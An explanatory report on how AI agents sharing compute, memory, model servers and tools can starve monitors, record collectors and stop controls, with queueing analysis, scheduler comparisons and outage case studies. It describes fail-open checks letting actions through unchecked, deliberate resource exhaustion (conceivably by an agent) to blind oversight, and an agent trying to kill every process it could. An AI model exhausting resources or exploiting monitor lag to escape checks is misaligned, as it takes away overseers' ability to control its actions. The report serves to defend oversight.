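# Keeping oversight running when AI agents compete for the same compute and tools

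## What is an oversight process, and what does it mean to starve one?

An AI agent carries out a task over many steps. At each step, it calls a language model to choose an action, carries out the action with a tool such as a command line or a database, and feeds the result into the next call. Organisations that run such task agents also run programs that check and record what the agents do, and they employ people who read the records and can halt an agent. Each of these programs is an oversight process, and so is each session in which one of these people works at a computer. Oversight processes often use the same computing capacity as the task agents.

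Suppose a company runs several hundred task agents and one monitor, an oversight process that reads the agents' actions and flags or blocks some of them. The agents and the monitor all call a language model on the same server, which answers ten requests a second in order of arrival. One morning, twelve requests arrive each second, so the backlog grows by two a second and reaches 1,200 after ten minutes. An agent then issues a command to delete a table of customer records. A gateway in front of the database sends the command to the monitor, whose own request to the model server joins the back of the queue and waits two minutes. The gateway waits only ten seconds for a verdict before letting the command through. The monitor correctly flags the deletion about 110 seconds after the table is deleted.

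The monitor lacked model-server time during the ten seconds when a verdict could have changed anything. Its judgement was sound, and nobody had attacked it or switched it off.

### Five kinds of oversight process

The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) sorts checks on agents by whether they run before a tool call, during execution or after it. For questions about capacity, it is more useful to sort oversight processes into five kinds by what each one needs and how long it can wait.

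A **check before an action** holds a tool call until there is a verdict, so any delay to the check also delays the agent. Some of these checks need little computation. The Open Agent Passport, a specification for authorising tool calls, compares each call with written policies and takes a median of 53 milliseconds, according to *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026), which proposes a related design. Other checks need much more. The system in *CARE* (2026) checks shell commands, the typed instructions an agent uses to operate a computer. It first applies fixed rules to the command and its context, then calls a language model for some commands, presumably the doubtful ones. Those commands cannot run until a model server is available to check them.

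A **review after the action** examines steps an agent has already taken, often many at once. The monitor in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reads an agent's whole trajectory, because individually acceptable steps can add up to something no one would have approved. Reading more text per verdict takes more model time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes rationing that time by having small classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token (the word-sized pieces of text a model produces) and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators that use much more computing power. A compute shortage could stall the investigators while the classifiers keep running, so flagged cases would pile up unresolved.

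The **collector** receives and stores records of what agents and their tools did, and every later review depends on it. Its load rises with the agents' activity, so it needs the most capacity when the agents are also taking the most. *Auditing Frameworks Need Resource Isolation* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) examined the programs that record activity inside an operating system and found that several widely used ones pass every event on the machine through a single collector thread, which can use only one processor core at a time.

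A **periodic audit** happens weekly or monthly. A person or a program samples the stored records, looks up what changed in the databases and perhaps repeats some of the agents' steps. The audit can use a lot of resources, but it can usually wait for a night when demand is low.

The **stop control** is how an operator or a monitor halts an agent. It needs very little capacity, but needs it immediately. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes two suitable Linux operations, one that freezes every process in a group until someone unfreezes it and one that kills the whole group. In many organisations the stop control also depends on people. At OpenAI the most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. To do this they must be able to log in and load a screen,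 both of which use shared machines.

### What oversight shares with the agents

When more processes want a resource than it can serve at once, a scheduler decides which goes next. An operating system has a scheduler for its processors, and a model server has one for its requests. Waiting requests form a queue. Some schedulers serve the queue in order of arrival, and others by priority, a rank attached to each request. Some schedulers can also preempt a process, which means interrupting it partway through and giving the resource to another. Operating systems do this with processors many times a second, so a long computation doesn't have to hold up a short one.

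A lock lets only one process at a time change something, such as a row in a database. A process takes the lock, makes its change and releases the lock, while any other process that needs the row waits. Schedulers do not normally take a lock away from its holder, because the holder may have left the data half changed. A high-priority monitor can therefore have to wait for a low-priority agent, which engineers call priority inversion.

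| Resource | What it is | Oversight that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Processor time | Turns on a machine's ordinary processors | Rule-based checks, the collector, the command line from which an operator stops an agent |
| Memory | Working space for running programs | The collector, which holds records there until it has stored them |
| Accelerator time | Turns on the specialised chips that run language models | Monitors that call a model |
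| Storage | Disk space, and the speed of writing to it | The collector, which cannot record on a full disk |
| Network | Capacity to carry data between machines | Records on their way in, verdicts and stop commands on their way out |
| Service quotas | Upper limits on how much an account may use in a period | Monitors and auditors that share an account with agents |
| Database connections | The limited number of sessions that a database keeps open | Reviews and audits that look up what an action changed |
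| Locks | The right to change something without interference | Any oversight process that must read or mark records while agents are changing them |

Average use is a poor guide to whether these resources run short. In the 144 coding tasks that Zheng and colleagues measured, agents used less than 14% of one processor core on average, yet their memory use could jump by as much as 2.9 gigabytes within a second. These bursts lasted only a second or two, so a graph of five-minute averages would hardly show them, but a collector that needed memory during one could fail to get it. Heavy use can also last longer and affect services beyond a single machine. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that sustained high-volume agent activity made an internal software-package server unavailable in July 2026.

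### Starvation and its near relatives

A process starves when it is ready to run but goes indefinitely without a resource it needs. The word comes from a puzzle by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra. Five philosophers sit round a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs the forks on both sides to eat. Two of them can eat in such a way that the philosopher between them never gets both forks. *Invariants and Home Spaces in Transition Systems and Petri Nets* (2023) points out that the system as a whole is still "live", since at any moment some philosopher can eat. The paper calls a step live if, from every state the system can reach, some continuation leads to that step. A step can meet this definition and still never happen in an endless run. So a model server can answer thousands of requests an hour and remain able at every moment to serve the monitor, without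 ever serving it.

Computer scientists have no single formal definition of starvation, according to *An ASM-based Characterization of Starvation-free Systems* (2017). Several define its absence instead. Leslie Lamport, a founder of the theory of distributed systems, calls a system starvation-free when each process "eventually receives service". This definition sets no time limit. However long a monitor has waited, it might still get its turn in the next second, so operators cannot prove starvation by watching the system for a finite time.

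For practical purposes oversight needs a bound. Let *W* be the time a request waits and *S* the time the work takes once it has started. Freedom from starvation demands only that *W* be finite for every request. A check with a deadline *D* demands more:

*W* + *S* ≤ *D*

In the company's case, *D* was ten seconds and *W* was 120, so the check failed even though its request was eventually served. A monthly audit has a *D* of days or weeks, so if it finds no free database connection on Monday, it can try again on Tuesday. The audit is harmed only if the shortage lasts longer than its schedule allows or the storage system deletes old records before anyone has read them. If a check that must run before an action waits indefinitely, it fails within seconds, and fails again for each action that comes up during the wait. The actions then go through unchecked if the check is fail-open (it lets an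 action proceed when it cannot run), or the agents stand still if it is fail-closed (it holds the action).

Several other conditions look like starvation from outside but need different remedies. Delay is a wait with a known upper limit, and a good design allows for it. Overload means that demand exceeds capacity for some time, so everybody waits. The company's server was overloaded, but it handled requests in order of arrival, so each of the monitor's requests would get its turn, though the wait grew by a fifth of a second for every second the overload lasted. The monitor would have been starved if the server had put agents' requests first and the agents alone had sent ten or more a second, because the server would have handled none of the monitor's requests during that time. More hardware relieves an overload, but it relieves this kind of starvation only while the agents leave some of the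 new capacity unused, because the server still puts their requests first.

Records can also be lost without any oversight process having to wait. A collector that cannot keep up may discard events while appearing to run normally. A delayed review can be finished when the load falls, but discarded records cannot be recovered. Jiang and colleagues found that Sysdig, a commercial auditing framework, could drop up to 90% of its records when one process produced a large number of events.

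A monitor that nobody switched on is not starved either. Before its August 2026 changes, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and its most advanced training runs, and did not monitor every run in which a model used tools. Extra capacity alone would not have helped with the runs left out, because no monitor was set up to examine them. The same holds for a check in the wrong place, which leaves the same gap whether the machine is idle or busy. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari, 2026) shows that a control covers only actions that cross the point where it sits, and that agents can also act by routes that do not cross it.

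### Three causes, none of which needs a shared motive

Most crowding-out probably comes from ordinary heavy load, when many agents doing what their users asked send requests at the same time. It can happen without anyone involved having thought about the monitor.

A faulty loop is an agent or a tool that repeats a step without making progress. Repetition is very common in agents' work. Zheng and colleagues found that an agent ran the same test command at least three times in a row in 28 of 33 tasks with one model and 108 of 111 with another. The longest run was 56 repeats. Much of this is presumably sound practice, since programmers also rerun a test after each correction, and it is hard to tell from the outside when repetition becomes a fault. OpenAI reports a clearer failure, in which a model had so many stuck file-search processes on a machine that every shell command hung. The model then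 tried to kill every process it was allowed to kill, but that command also timed out. An operator who tried to halt the agent through the same shell would probably have been delayed too, which is a reason to give the stop control a separate route.

Someone, or conceivably an agent, can also deliberately exhaust a resource so that oversight cannot have it. Jiang and colleagues studied this case, assuming an attacker without administrator rights, and found that many requests to a demanding web application were enough to overwhelm the collector on the same machine. A sudden rush of real customers would put the same kind of load on it.

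A scheduler receives requests without the reasons behind them, so most defences work whether an overload is accidental or deliberate. For example, a reservation guarantees the monitor a set amount of a resource whatever other processes demand, which protects it during ordinary heavy use as well as during an attack. Other defences depend on the cause. A cap on each process may contain one runaway loop but still allow a large total load from many processes, so a cap meant to withstand deliberate exhaustion has to apply to everything that one user or agent runs. The cause also matters afterwards, when someone has to decide whether to add capacity, repair a tool or investigate the agent.

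### Four measures

Coverage is the number of agents' actions that oversight examines divided by the number the agents take. If the count of actions taken comes from the collector, and the collector is dropping records, the count omits the missing actions and coverage looks better than it is. Toyoda and colleagues avoid this by comparing a control's own records with independent observations from the operating system's kernel. They class each action as checked, bypassed or prevented. They study where a control sits, but the same comparison would also reveal a well-placed control that cannot keep up.

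Lag is the time between an action and its examination. It has three parts: the time the record takes to reach the monitor, the time the monitor waits for resources, and the time it then spends working. Only the wait for resources comes from competition. The working time can be large even when nothing else is running on the machine. *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (2026) illustrates this with an experiment in which monitoring agents were scored on how soon they spotted faults, such as memory leaks, in a running application's logs. Across 34 tasks, agents that reasoned while the logs were still arriving were about as accurate as comparable agents that worked in sequence, and significantly faster.

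Published speed targets do not always measure from the time of the action. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring surfaces a concern. Staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so up to an hour can pass between the first sign and a pause even if everyone meets the target. Any delay between the action and the first sign adds to that hour. Average lag can also mislead if it leaves out unfinished reviews. If a monitor examines 60 of 100 actions within two seconds and the other 40 are still in its queue, the average over finished reviews is under two seconds. A fair average includes each unfinished review, counted by how long it has been waiting so far.

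The share of records lost is the number that never reached storage divided by the number produced. The number produced has to come from the source, before the collector handles the records, for example from serial numbers that leave a gap wherever a record is missing.

Time to gain access is the wait *W* from above, the time between an oversight process requesting a resource and getting it. The request could be a monitor's call to a model server, an auditor's attempt to open a database connection, or an operator's login. The slowest cases matter more than the average because an operator may need the stop control only once a year, quite possibly on the day the machines are busiest.

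## How do working agents crowd out oversight, and has it happened?

An oversight process is more likely to get a resource in time when agents leave more of it free, and the amount that coding agents leave free changes from one second to the next. Zheng and colleagues measured how much these agents used on a single machine with 24 processor cores and 128 gigabytes of memory. They gave repair jobs from real open-source projects to Claude Code, Anthropic's program for letting a model write and test software. The model GLM-4.7-Flash did 111 jobs and Claude Haiku 4.5 did 33 of the same ones, for a total of 144 runs. Each run had its own container, a sealed-off space with its own files and programs, and the researchers set no limits on what a container could use.

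Calls to the model took 40 to 45% of the time a job needed. Starting the container and running tools took the rest, and both load the agent's own machine. Giving a monitor a separate model server would therefore not help a collector that runs on the same machine as the agents.

### Memory runs out first

Memory limits how many agents fit on the machine. A run could need 2 to 4 gigabytes at its peak, so the machine has room for only 32 to 64 agents if each has its peak amount reserved. Even 64 agents would keep only about a third of the 24 cores busy.

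Most of the time an agent needs far less memory than it does at its peak. The agent program itself uses about 185 megabytes throughout, and the tools it starts use the rest while they run. Commands that look through files added 4.5 megabytes on average, while the heavier test runs added more than 500. In the most extreme run, memory use averaged 264 megabytes and peaked at 4,060, 15.4 times the average, then fell back within seconds. Zheng and colleagues put the ratio of peak to average at two to three for ordinary web services.

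A gap this wide tempts an operator to run more agents than the machine could hold if they all peaked at once. Suppose 300 agents are all doing that extreme job on the 128-gigabyte machine. Between bursts they use 230 megabytes each, or 69 gigabytes in total, which leaves 59 gigabytes free. Each burst needs another 3.8 gigabytes, so fifteen agents can burst at once, but there isn't enough memory for a sixteenth. If the bursts came at random, fewer than three would overlap on average, and sixteen would hardly ever overlap.

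However, bursts are more likely at some points in a run than at others. The peaks that Zheng and colleagues recorded came about two-thirds of the way through a run on average, and agents ran most of their shell commands, including tests, in the middle and later stages. If a nightly job starts all 300 agents in the same minute, many of them will be testing at the same time. A collector on that machine would probably need extra memory then too. When memory runs out, Linux kills a process to free some, and that process can be the collector unless the operator has exempted it.

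### Why the usual limits fit badly

Zheng and colleagues argue that Linux's two limits for capping each agent's memory, the obvious defence, are poorly suited to a load with such short, high peaks. When a group of processes exceeds the hard limit, the system kills processes in the group. When it exceeds the soft limit, the system slows the group down while trying to recover memory. A hard limit set at the peak leaves over 90% of the allotted memory unused, and one set at the average kills agents in the middle of their tests. The soft limit applies to the whole container, so the system may take memory from the agent program even when a test caused the excess.

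Killing an agent is also more disruptive than killing most programs. The agent loses minutes of accumulated context, and a restart repeats the setup of the container and the agent program, which took 31 to 48% of a job's total time. The new attempt may also go quite differently. When the researchers ran one job three times, it took 402, 222 and 259 seconds and produced three different solutions.

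That variation makes past use a poor basis for setting limits. Peak memory ranged from 197 megabytes to 4 gigabytes across jobs, a 20-fold difference, and the amount of text the model wrote was almost no help in predicting it. Memory use can also grow within a run, so a limit that is high enough for the first attempt at a test may be too low for later ones. Most agents repeated tests, and memory left over from earlier attempts built up to as much as 502 megabytes.

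Some operators use programs that monitor memory pressure and intervene when it rises. Zheng and colleagues consider these too slow, because they take tens of milliseconds to detect the rise, choose a response and carry it out. In the fastest rise they recorded, an agent took about 150 megabytes more in 50 milliseconds, so the delay matters on a machine that is nearly full and much less on one with a few gigabytes to spare. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers across many machines, can adjust memory allotments automatically, but this takes minutes or requires a restart.

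Capping each agent's memory helps a monitor on the same machine only if the caps together leave room for the monitor. With 4 gigabytes reserved for the monitor and a 4-gigabyte cap on each agent, the machine can hold 31 agents. An operator who wants to run 300 has to accept that they could together try to use more memory than the machine has, and needs a way to decide which processes wait when that happens.

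### A controller that makes less important agents wait

AgentCgroup, the controller that Zheng and colleagues built, makes that decision inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. It puts each shell command an agent runs in its own temporary group, so a limit can apply to one test run without affecting the agent program. Small programs loaded into the kernel monitor each group's memory. When a high-priority group comes under memory pressure, they delay low-priority groups' requests for more memory, then freeze those groups if that is not enough, with killing as a last resort.

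Before running a command, the agent can also declare whether it expects the command to need much memory, and the controller sets the command's soft limit accordingly. If the command fails for lack of memory, the agent gets a plain-language message that gives the peak memory use and suggests trying something smaller. The controller treats the agent's declarations as advice because they can be wrong.

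The researchers tested a prototype of the controller by replaying the recorded memory use of three agent sessions at 50 times the original speed, on a smaller machine with four cores and 16 gigabytes of memory. One session had high priority and two had low priority. In the first test, the three sessions needed up to 1,233 megabytes between them but had only 1,100. Without the controller, Linux killed one of the low-priority sessions. With it, all three finished, and the high-priority session took 2.8% longer.

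The second test allowed 1,300 megabytes and measured how long the high-priority session waited for memory. The 95th-percentile wait, which only the slowest 5% of requests exceed, fell 29%, from about 71 milliseconds to 50. The typical wait hardly changed.

Zheng and colleagues call these results preliminary, and they did not test monitors. Their high-priority session was another coding agent. An operator could give a collector the same priority, and the kernel would presumably delay the agents to protect it. But a collector needs more memory as the agents become more active, whereas the three replayed sessions were independent of one another. The first test also did not show the controller saving an important process, because the session that Linux killed without the controller was a low-priority one. The prototype depends on changes to the Linux kernel that were still under review when the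 paper appeared. It mainly covers processor time and memory, so it would not help a monitor that is waiting for a model server.

### The same pressure on a shared tool

Agents can also overload a tool that a whole company shares. Source control stores a company's code and a record of every change and who made it, so anyone who audits coding agents depends on it. At Anthropic, it became the biggest bottleneck in development as the number of daily merges (changes accepted into the shared code) grew. GitLab's *Scaling Git for the agentic software factory* (2026) reports that merges rose from about 2,500 a day in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September.

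Reading the code was itself a heavy load. Second Thoughts' *Anthropic's Scion* quotes Anthropic's engineers as saying that automated testing alone fetched the code about 25 million times a day. A compressed copy takes more than 25 gigabytes, so fetching it whole each time would have moved over 600 million gigabytes a day. The engineers set up several hundred internal servers with copies of the code, but these became harder to run as merges increased. Anthropic eventually replaced Git, the standard version control system, with its own system, Scion.

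Nearly all the programs using the old system were agents or automated jobs, according to a Japanese trade press article, @IT's *1年以内に他社も「もうGitは限界」 1日3万マージに激増のAnthropicが明かす「AIエージェント規模」開発インフラ構築の裏側* (2026). An auditor looking up who changed a file would have used the same servers. The published accounts describe slow development but mention no delayed audits, so they are evidence that agents strained a tool oversight needs, but not that oversight failed.

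The growth changed how Anthropic examines code. @IT reports that, with thousands of merges running in parallel, the company could no longer lock the whole repository for each one, so it now concentrates on automated tests after the merge and before the code goes into use. Engineers on the Scion project review the intention behind each change and no longer read the code line by line. Both are reasonable responses to the volume, and the tests still run before a fault can harm users. But a faulty change can now sit in the shared code for a while before a test finds it, and other agents may build on it in the meantime.

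More hardware would not have spared the engineers that choice, because the shortage was of people's time. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) says that the volume of agents' activity strains human oversight by causing fatigue and automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output without checking it. Its list of controls includes limits on how many sub-agents may run at once, how often they may call services and how much they may consume. It recommends these limits mainly for when sub-agents keep running after the agent directing them has stopped, but they would also keep down the number of actions that reviewers have to look at.

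Faster source control may add to reviewers' load. GitLab expects the bottleneck to move to testing, security review and deployment. The company sells source-control software and has an interest in this view, but figures from its own service are consistent with it. Over a year, its customers submitted 50% more code changes but started only 40% more automated test and deployment runs, or about 7% fewer runs per change. That drop may only mean that customers grouped more changes into each run.

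### Three outages in which operators lost their tools

Large computing services have experienced the second half of the problem, in which an overloaded resource also disables monitoring or control. Three operators have published detailed accounts of such outages, none of which were caused by AI agents.

On 2 June 2019, a fault let a program that automates maintenance in Google's data centres stop jobs in several locations at once. Because of two configuration errors, those jobs included the software that controls the network. The network kept running on its last settings for a few minutes and then withdrew routes between the affected locations. Treynor Sloss (2019) wrote in *An update on Sunday's service disruption* that the affected regions stopped using more than half of their network capacity, leaving too little for the usual traffic.

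Google's engineers received an alert within two minutes, but their diagnostic tools had to send data over the same congested network. Google Cloud (2019) reported that the failure of those tools "significantly hampered" the search for the cause, which engineers didn't find until 13:01, an hour and a quarter after the outage started. The congestion also made it hard to tell which customers the outage affected, and later slowed work to restore the configuration. Full service returned at 16:10.

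Treynor Sloss explains that the network automatically dropped large transfers that could wait and kept small, urgent ones. This evidently did not leave enough capacity for the engineers' tools, because the engineers still had to fall back on emergency plans, which included lowering the priority of less critical traffic and travelling to specially protected facilities.

Google stopped the maintenance program and promised to make its cluster software reject any request to stop jobs in several locations at once. It also planned to store a copy of the network's configuration in each location, so engineers would not have to rebuild it, and to let the network run longer without its control software. For the diagnostic tools, Google Cloud promised to review its emergency tools and procedures and test them against this kind of network failure.

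Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, keeps its monitoring on an internal network, separate from the main network that carries customers' programs. The internal network also carries the directory that services use to find each other's addresses. At 7:30 in the morning on 7 December 2021, an automatic increase in one service's capacity set off a surge of connections from many programs on the internal network, which overloaded the devices connecting the two networks. Programs whose connections failed tried again, adding to the load, and a fault that had gone unnoticed for years kept them from waiting long enough between attempts.

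The congestion immediately cut off real-time monitoring data, according to AWS (2021). Operators turned to logs, found errors in the address directory and moved its traffic away from the congested devices by 9:28. This stopped the errors, but the congestion continued and the operators still had no monitoring data. Every fix took longer because the systems they use to install changes also ran on the internal network. The devices recovered fully at 14:22, almost seven hours after the surge began. Customers also had trouble following events because data from the monitoring service AWS sells them arrived late, and a small part was never recorded.

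Running the monitoring on a separate internal network did not protect it, because its traffic shared connecting devices with all other traffic between the two networks. The surge also came from other services on the internal network. AWS switched off the automatic scaling that had triggered the surge, began work on the retry fault and added network settings to protect the connecting devices. It also announced a new version of its public status page and a support system that would run in several regions at once, since the outage had impaired both.

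On 11 December 2024, a new monitoring service overloaded OpenAI's systems. OpenAI runs its services on hundreds of clusters, groups of machines that Kubernetes manages. Each cluster has a control plane, the part that administers it, and engineers work on the cluster by sending requests to the control plane's servers. OpenAI installed the new service to collect measurements that would give it a better view of these systems. *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024) explains that the service made every machine in a cluster send resource-intensive requests to the control plane, and that each request used more resources in larger clusters.

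If the work needed to answer a request grows in proportion to the size of the cluster, a cluster with ten times as many machines receives ten times as many requests, each needing ten times as much work, so the load is a hundred times greater. That explains why a trial on a test cluster showed no problem. Before installing the service, OpenAI had checked how much processor time and memory it would use, but not how it would affect the control plane's servers. Machines also kept copies of one another's addresses for up to 20 minutes, so services kept working for a while after the control plane failed, and the faulty change continued to spread.

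Alerts reached the engineers at 15:13, and they knew the cause by 15:16. To fix it, they needed to remove the telemetry service through the control plane, but the overload had locked them out. They tried shrinking the clusters, blocking the network route by which new requests reached the control plane, and giving its servers more capacity, all at once. The first cluster recovered at 16:36 and the last at 19:38, more than four hours after the engineers had found the cause. OpenAI then planned, among other measures, to introduce changes in stages, make its services less dependent on the control plane, and give engineers emergency access to it.

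Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the recent OpenAI public incident write-up* (2024) cites the outage as an example of a system meant to improve reliability behaving unexpectedly and causing a failure. Oversight of AI agents could cause a similar failure. If each agent had its own monitor, and each monitor fetched a list of all running agents before every check, the load would grow with the square of the number of agents. Oversight therefore needs limits on its own load, as well as protection from the agents' load.

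### No documented case of a starved AI monitor

Research papers do not appear to document any case in which AI agents starved their AI monitor of resources. Companies may have recorded such cases only in internal incident reports. They may also have missed some, because a starved monitor sends no alerts, just like a working monitor with nothing to report. An operator can tell the two apart only by measuring the monitor's lag or coverage.

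The existing evidence covers separately how agents strain shared resources and how oversight fails when those resources are overloaded. Zheng and colleagues show that agents' demand for memory can jump within a second, and Anthropic's experience shows that a growing number of agents can exceed the capacity of a tool that auditors also depend on. The outages show that monitoring, diagnostic tools and operators' access can fail when they share an overloaded resource, even at companies that are very experienced in running such systems. Jiang and colleagues came closer to connecting the two when they made collectors lose records under heavy load, but they produced that load with ordinary programs and web requests rather than agents. It would be fairly simple to run real agents and a real monitor on one machine and measure the monitor's lag as the number of agents rises.

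The outages don't show how often oversight fails in this way, because operators publish detailed accounts mainly of large failures, and nobody has counted the busy days on which monitoring kept working. Delays also have different consequences in agent oversight. Engineers at Google and AWS needed their tools to repair a service, and an hour's delay made the outage an hour longer. A monitor that checks agents' actions before they take effect may have only seconds, and a late verdict cannot always undo what the agent did.

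Many AI monitors read text and call a model over the network, so an operator may be able to move them to other machines more easily than Google could move its diagnostic traffic to another network. But their failure can be easier to miss. During all three outages, customers' services slowed or stopped, so the operators could not overlook the problem. When a fail-open monitor runs short of compute, the agents carry on without waiting for its verdicts and may even finish sooner, so their users have no reason to complain.

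## Is it enough to give oversight a higher priority?

The scheduler can take oversight's requests before the agents'. On a shared server that is busy but not overloaded, this removes almost all of a monitor's waiting and slows the agents only a little. But a faulty monitor with top priority can stop all other work, and high priority doesn't help the monitor if agents can claim it too. Some recent schedulers for agents do the opposite, serving users' requests first and background work such as logging last.

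### How schedulers choose the next request

The simplest rule is first come, first served. *Astraea* (2025), which proposes a scheduler for agents, says this rule is guaranteed to prevent starvation, since every request eventually gets its turn. But one long request delays everything behind it, and whoever sends the most requests gets the most service. If agents send fifty requests for each one from the monitor, the monitor's request waits in a queue made up almost entirely of agents' requests.

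Taking short requests first lowers the average wait, but long requests may wait a long time. Virtamo's university lecture notes, *Priority queues*, compare this to a photocopier queue where people let someone with a single page go ahead of someone copying a whole report. *Justitia* (2025) tested the effect by submitting one large summarising job and then a new small job every second. Under a shortest-first rule, the large job's delay kept growing with the number of small jobs, while under the paper's own fair-sharing rule it stayed within a limit. A monitor that reads an agent's whole trajectory also sends long requests, so a shortest-first server would rank it below most agents, even though nobody decided that it should.

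Under strict priority, the scheduler always takes a request from the highest class that has one waiting. Lower classes get the remaining time, and they may get none if the classes above them can keep the server busy.

Ageing softens both rules by raising a request's rank as it waits. In *Multi-Layer Scheduling for MoE-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), short requests go first, but a longer one moves to high priority once it has waited beyond a set time. *Fairness-Aware and Latency-Controllable Scheduling for Chunked-Prefill LLM Serving* (2026) lets the operator tune how quickly waiting makes up for length. This scheduler first sets aside capacity for answers the model is already generating, so even a request that has reached the front of the queue through ageing may have to wait for capacity.

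Ageing has two weaknesses for oversight. If a request must wait a minute before it moves up, ageing cannot help a check with a ten-second deadline, although it may be enough for a review after the action. Ageing can also stop working during a long overload. *Chimera* (2026) promotes a request after the scheduler has passed over it a certain number of times, but sorts promoted requests by their original priority. If the agents' requests have also waited long enough to be promoted, the monitor's requests are behind them again.

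Weighted sharing gives each class a fraction of the server's time while it has work waiting, and gives any unused time to the others. No class with a share can starve, but a class that needs more than its share falls steadily behind when the others are busy.

### A monitor and its agents on one server

Alan Cobham's *Priority Assignment in Waiting Line Problems* (1954) gives a formula for the average wait under strict priority. One of its examples is a crowded communication channel that carries urgent and routine messages. The formula shows how much a higher priority shortens a monitor's average wait.

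Suppose a model server handles one request at a time and never interrupts a request once it has started. Requests arrive independently at random moments (Poisson arrivals). Each takes one second on average, and the times are exponentially distributed, so most are short and a few are much longer. The agents' requests take up 80% of the server's time, a load of 0.80, and the monitor's take up 16%, a load of 0.16, so the server is busy 96% of the time.

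Call the load of the upper class *ρ*₁ and that of the lower class *ρ*₂. Let *R* be the average time that a new arrival waits for the server to finish the request in progress. A request in the upper class waits for *R* and for the upper-class requests already in the queue, which hold *ρ*₁*W*₁ seconds of work on average:

*W*₁ = *R* + *ρ*₁*W*₁, so *W*₁ = *R* / (1 − *ρ*₁)

A request in the lower class waits for *R*, for the queued work of both classes, and for any upper-class requests that arrive during its wait and overtake it:

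*W*₂ = *R* + *ρ*₁*W*₁ + *ρ*₂*W*₂ + *ρ*₁*W*₂, so *W*₂ = *R* / ((1 − *ρ*₁)(1 − *ρ*₁ − *ρ*₂))

With exponential times, a request in progress needs another second on average, however long it has already run. The server is busy for 96% of arrivals, so *R* is 0.96 seconds. If the monitor ranks below the agents, it waits 0.96 / (0.20 × 0.04), or 120 seconds. If it ranks above them, it waits 0.96 / 0.84, or 1.14 seconds.

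| Order | Monitor's mean wait at load 0.96 | Agents' mean wait at load 0.96 | Monitor's wait after an hour at load 1.08 | Agents' wait after an hour at load 1.08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents first | 120 s | 4.8 s | about 48 min | about 10 s |
| Common queue | 24 s | 24 s | about 5 min | about 5 min |
| Monitor first | 1.14 s | 28.6 s | about 1.2 s | about 6 min |

Suppose the monitor's verdict has to arrive within ten seconds, as in the example of the deleted customer table. In the common queue, about 64% of the monitor's requests would wait longer than that before the server started on them. If the server gave the monitor's requests priority, only about one in 4,600 would wait that long.

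This makes the agents wait an extra 4.6 seconds per request. Virtamo's notes include a theorem by the queueing theorist Leonard Kleinrock that explains why one class's wait can't fall without another's rising. If each class's load is multiplied by its mean wait, the sum of the results is the same whatever order the server uses, provided that it never idles while work is waiting. In the example, the sum is always 23.04. The monitor's load is only a fifth of the agents', so each second added to the agents' mean wait takes five off the monitor's. If the two loads were equal, each second added to the agents' mean wait would take only one off the monitor's.

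The last two columns of the table show an overload, with the agents' load at 0.90 and the monitor's at 0.18. Cobham's formula doesn't cover this case. Cobham (1955), in *Letter to the Editor – Priority Assignment*, withdrew his claim that it did after a colleague pointed out that the formula fails when more work arrives than the server can handle. The waits grow for as long as the overload lasts, so they have to be calculated for a particular moment.

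If the agents go first, the monitor gets 10% of the server's time but needs 18%. It falls behind by 0.08 seconds of work every second, or 288 seconds an hour. The server clears this backlog at a tenth of its speed, so a monitor request that arrives after an hour waits about 48 minutes. If the monitor goes first, its requests wait 1 / (1 − 0.18), or about 1.2 seconds, however long the overload lasts. The agents then have the 288-second backlog after an hour, but the server spends 82% of its time on their requests, so they wait about six minutes.

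Weighted sharing gives a result in between. With a guaranteed 20% of the server, the monitor would keep up during the overload, but its requests would take an average of 50 seconds from arrival to answer. The wait is this long because the monitor's share is only slightly larger than its load. A 30% share would cut the average to about eight seconds.

These figures are only a guide to a real model server, which usually works on many requests at once. Virtamo warns that the analysis does not extend easily to several servers. Agents that start together also send their requests in bursts, which makes waits longer at any average load.

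Even with top priority, the monitor's wait depends on how long the agents' requests take, because the server finishes any request it has started. If the agents sent a tenth as many requests but each took ten seconds on average, their load would stay at 0.80, but the monitor's mean wait would rise from 1.14 seconds to 9.7. A server that could interrupt an agent's request and resume it later would cut the monitor's mean wait to 0.19 seconds in both cases.

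### Urgent work and critical work

Most organisations have several kinds of oversight to rank, and they may want to give all of them top priority because all are important. Engineers who build aircraft computers have studied a similar problem, called mixed-criticality scheduling, in which tasks of very different importance share a processor. A task's criticality is how much harm follows if it fails, which is different from its urgency, or how soon it has to finish.

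*Preemptive Scheduling of Multi-Criticality Systems with Varying Degrees of Execution Time Assurance* (Vestal, 2007) started this line of research. Vestal, an engineer at Honeywell, took his criticality levels from an aviation software standard, in which an error in a level A task might cause the loss of the aircraft and an error in a level D task is at worst an inconvenience. He observed that engineers usually assume a longer maximum running time for a task when exceeding that maximum would do more harm.

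His example has two tasks. The urgent one starts every two seconds and has to finish within two seconds. It normally runs for at most one second, but the most cautious estimate is two. The critical one starts every four seconds, has to finish within four seconds and needs one second to run. Ranking by deadline puts the urgent task first. If that task takes the full two seconds every time, it occupies the whole processor and the critical task never runs. If the critical task goes first instead, it finishes after one second, and the urgent task still meets its deadline if it runs for its normal one second.

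Criticality alone is not a good basis for ranking tasks. Burns and Davis (2022), in *Mixed Criticality Systems*, reproduce a comparison on randomly generated sets of 20 tasks, about half of them highly critical. Ranking purely by criticality met the deadlines of the fewest sets. It can put a critical task that could have waited ahead of an urgent, less critical one, which then misses its deadline for no benefit. The best methods there consider deadlines when ranking tasks, and they run every task until one exceeds its normal running time, then drop the less critical ones.

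An operator of AI agents can separate the two decisions in the same way. Urgency mainly determines which request goes next, and criticality determines what to give up when there isn't enough capacity for everything. A check before an irreversible action is both urgent and critical. A reply to a customer is urgent, but a late one usually does little harm. A monthly audit is critical, but thousands of other requests can go ahead of it as long as it finishes on time.

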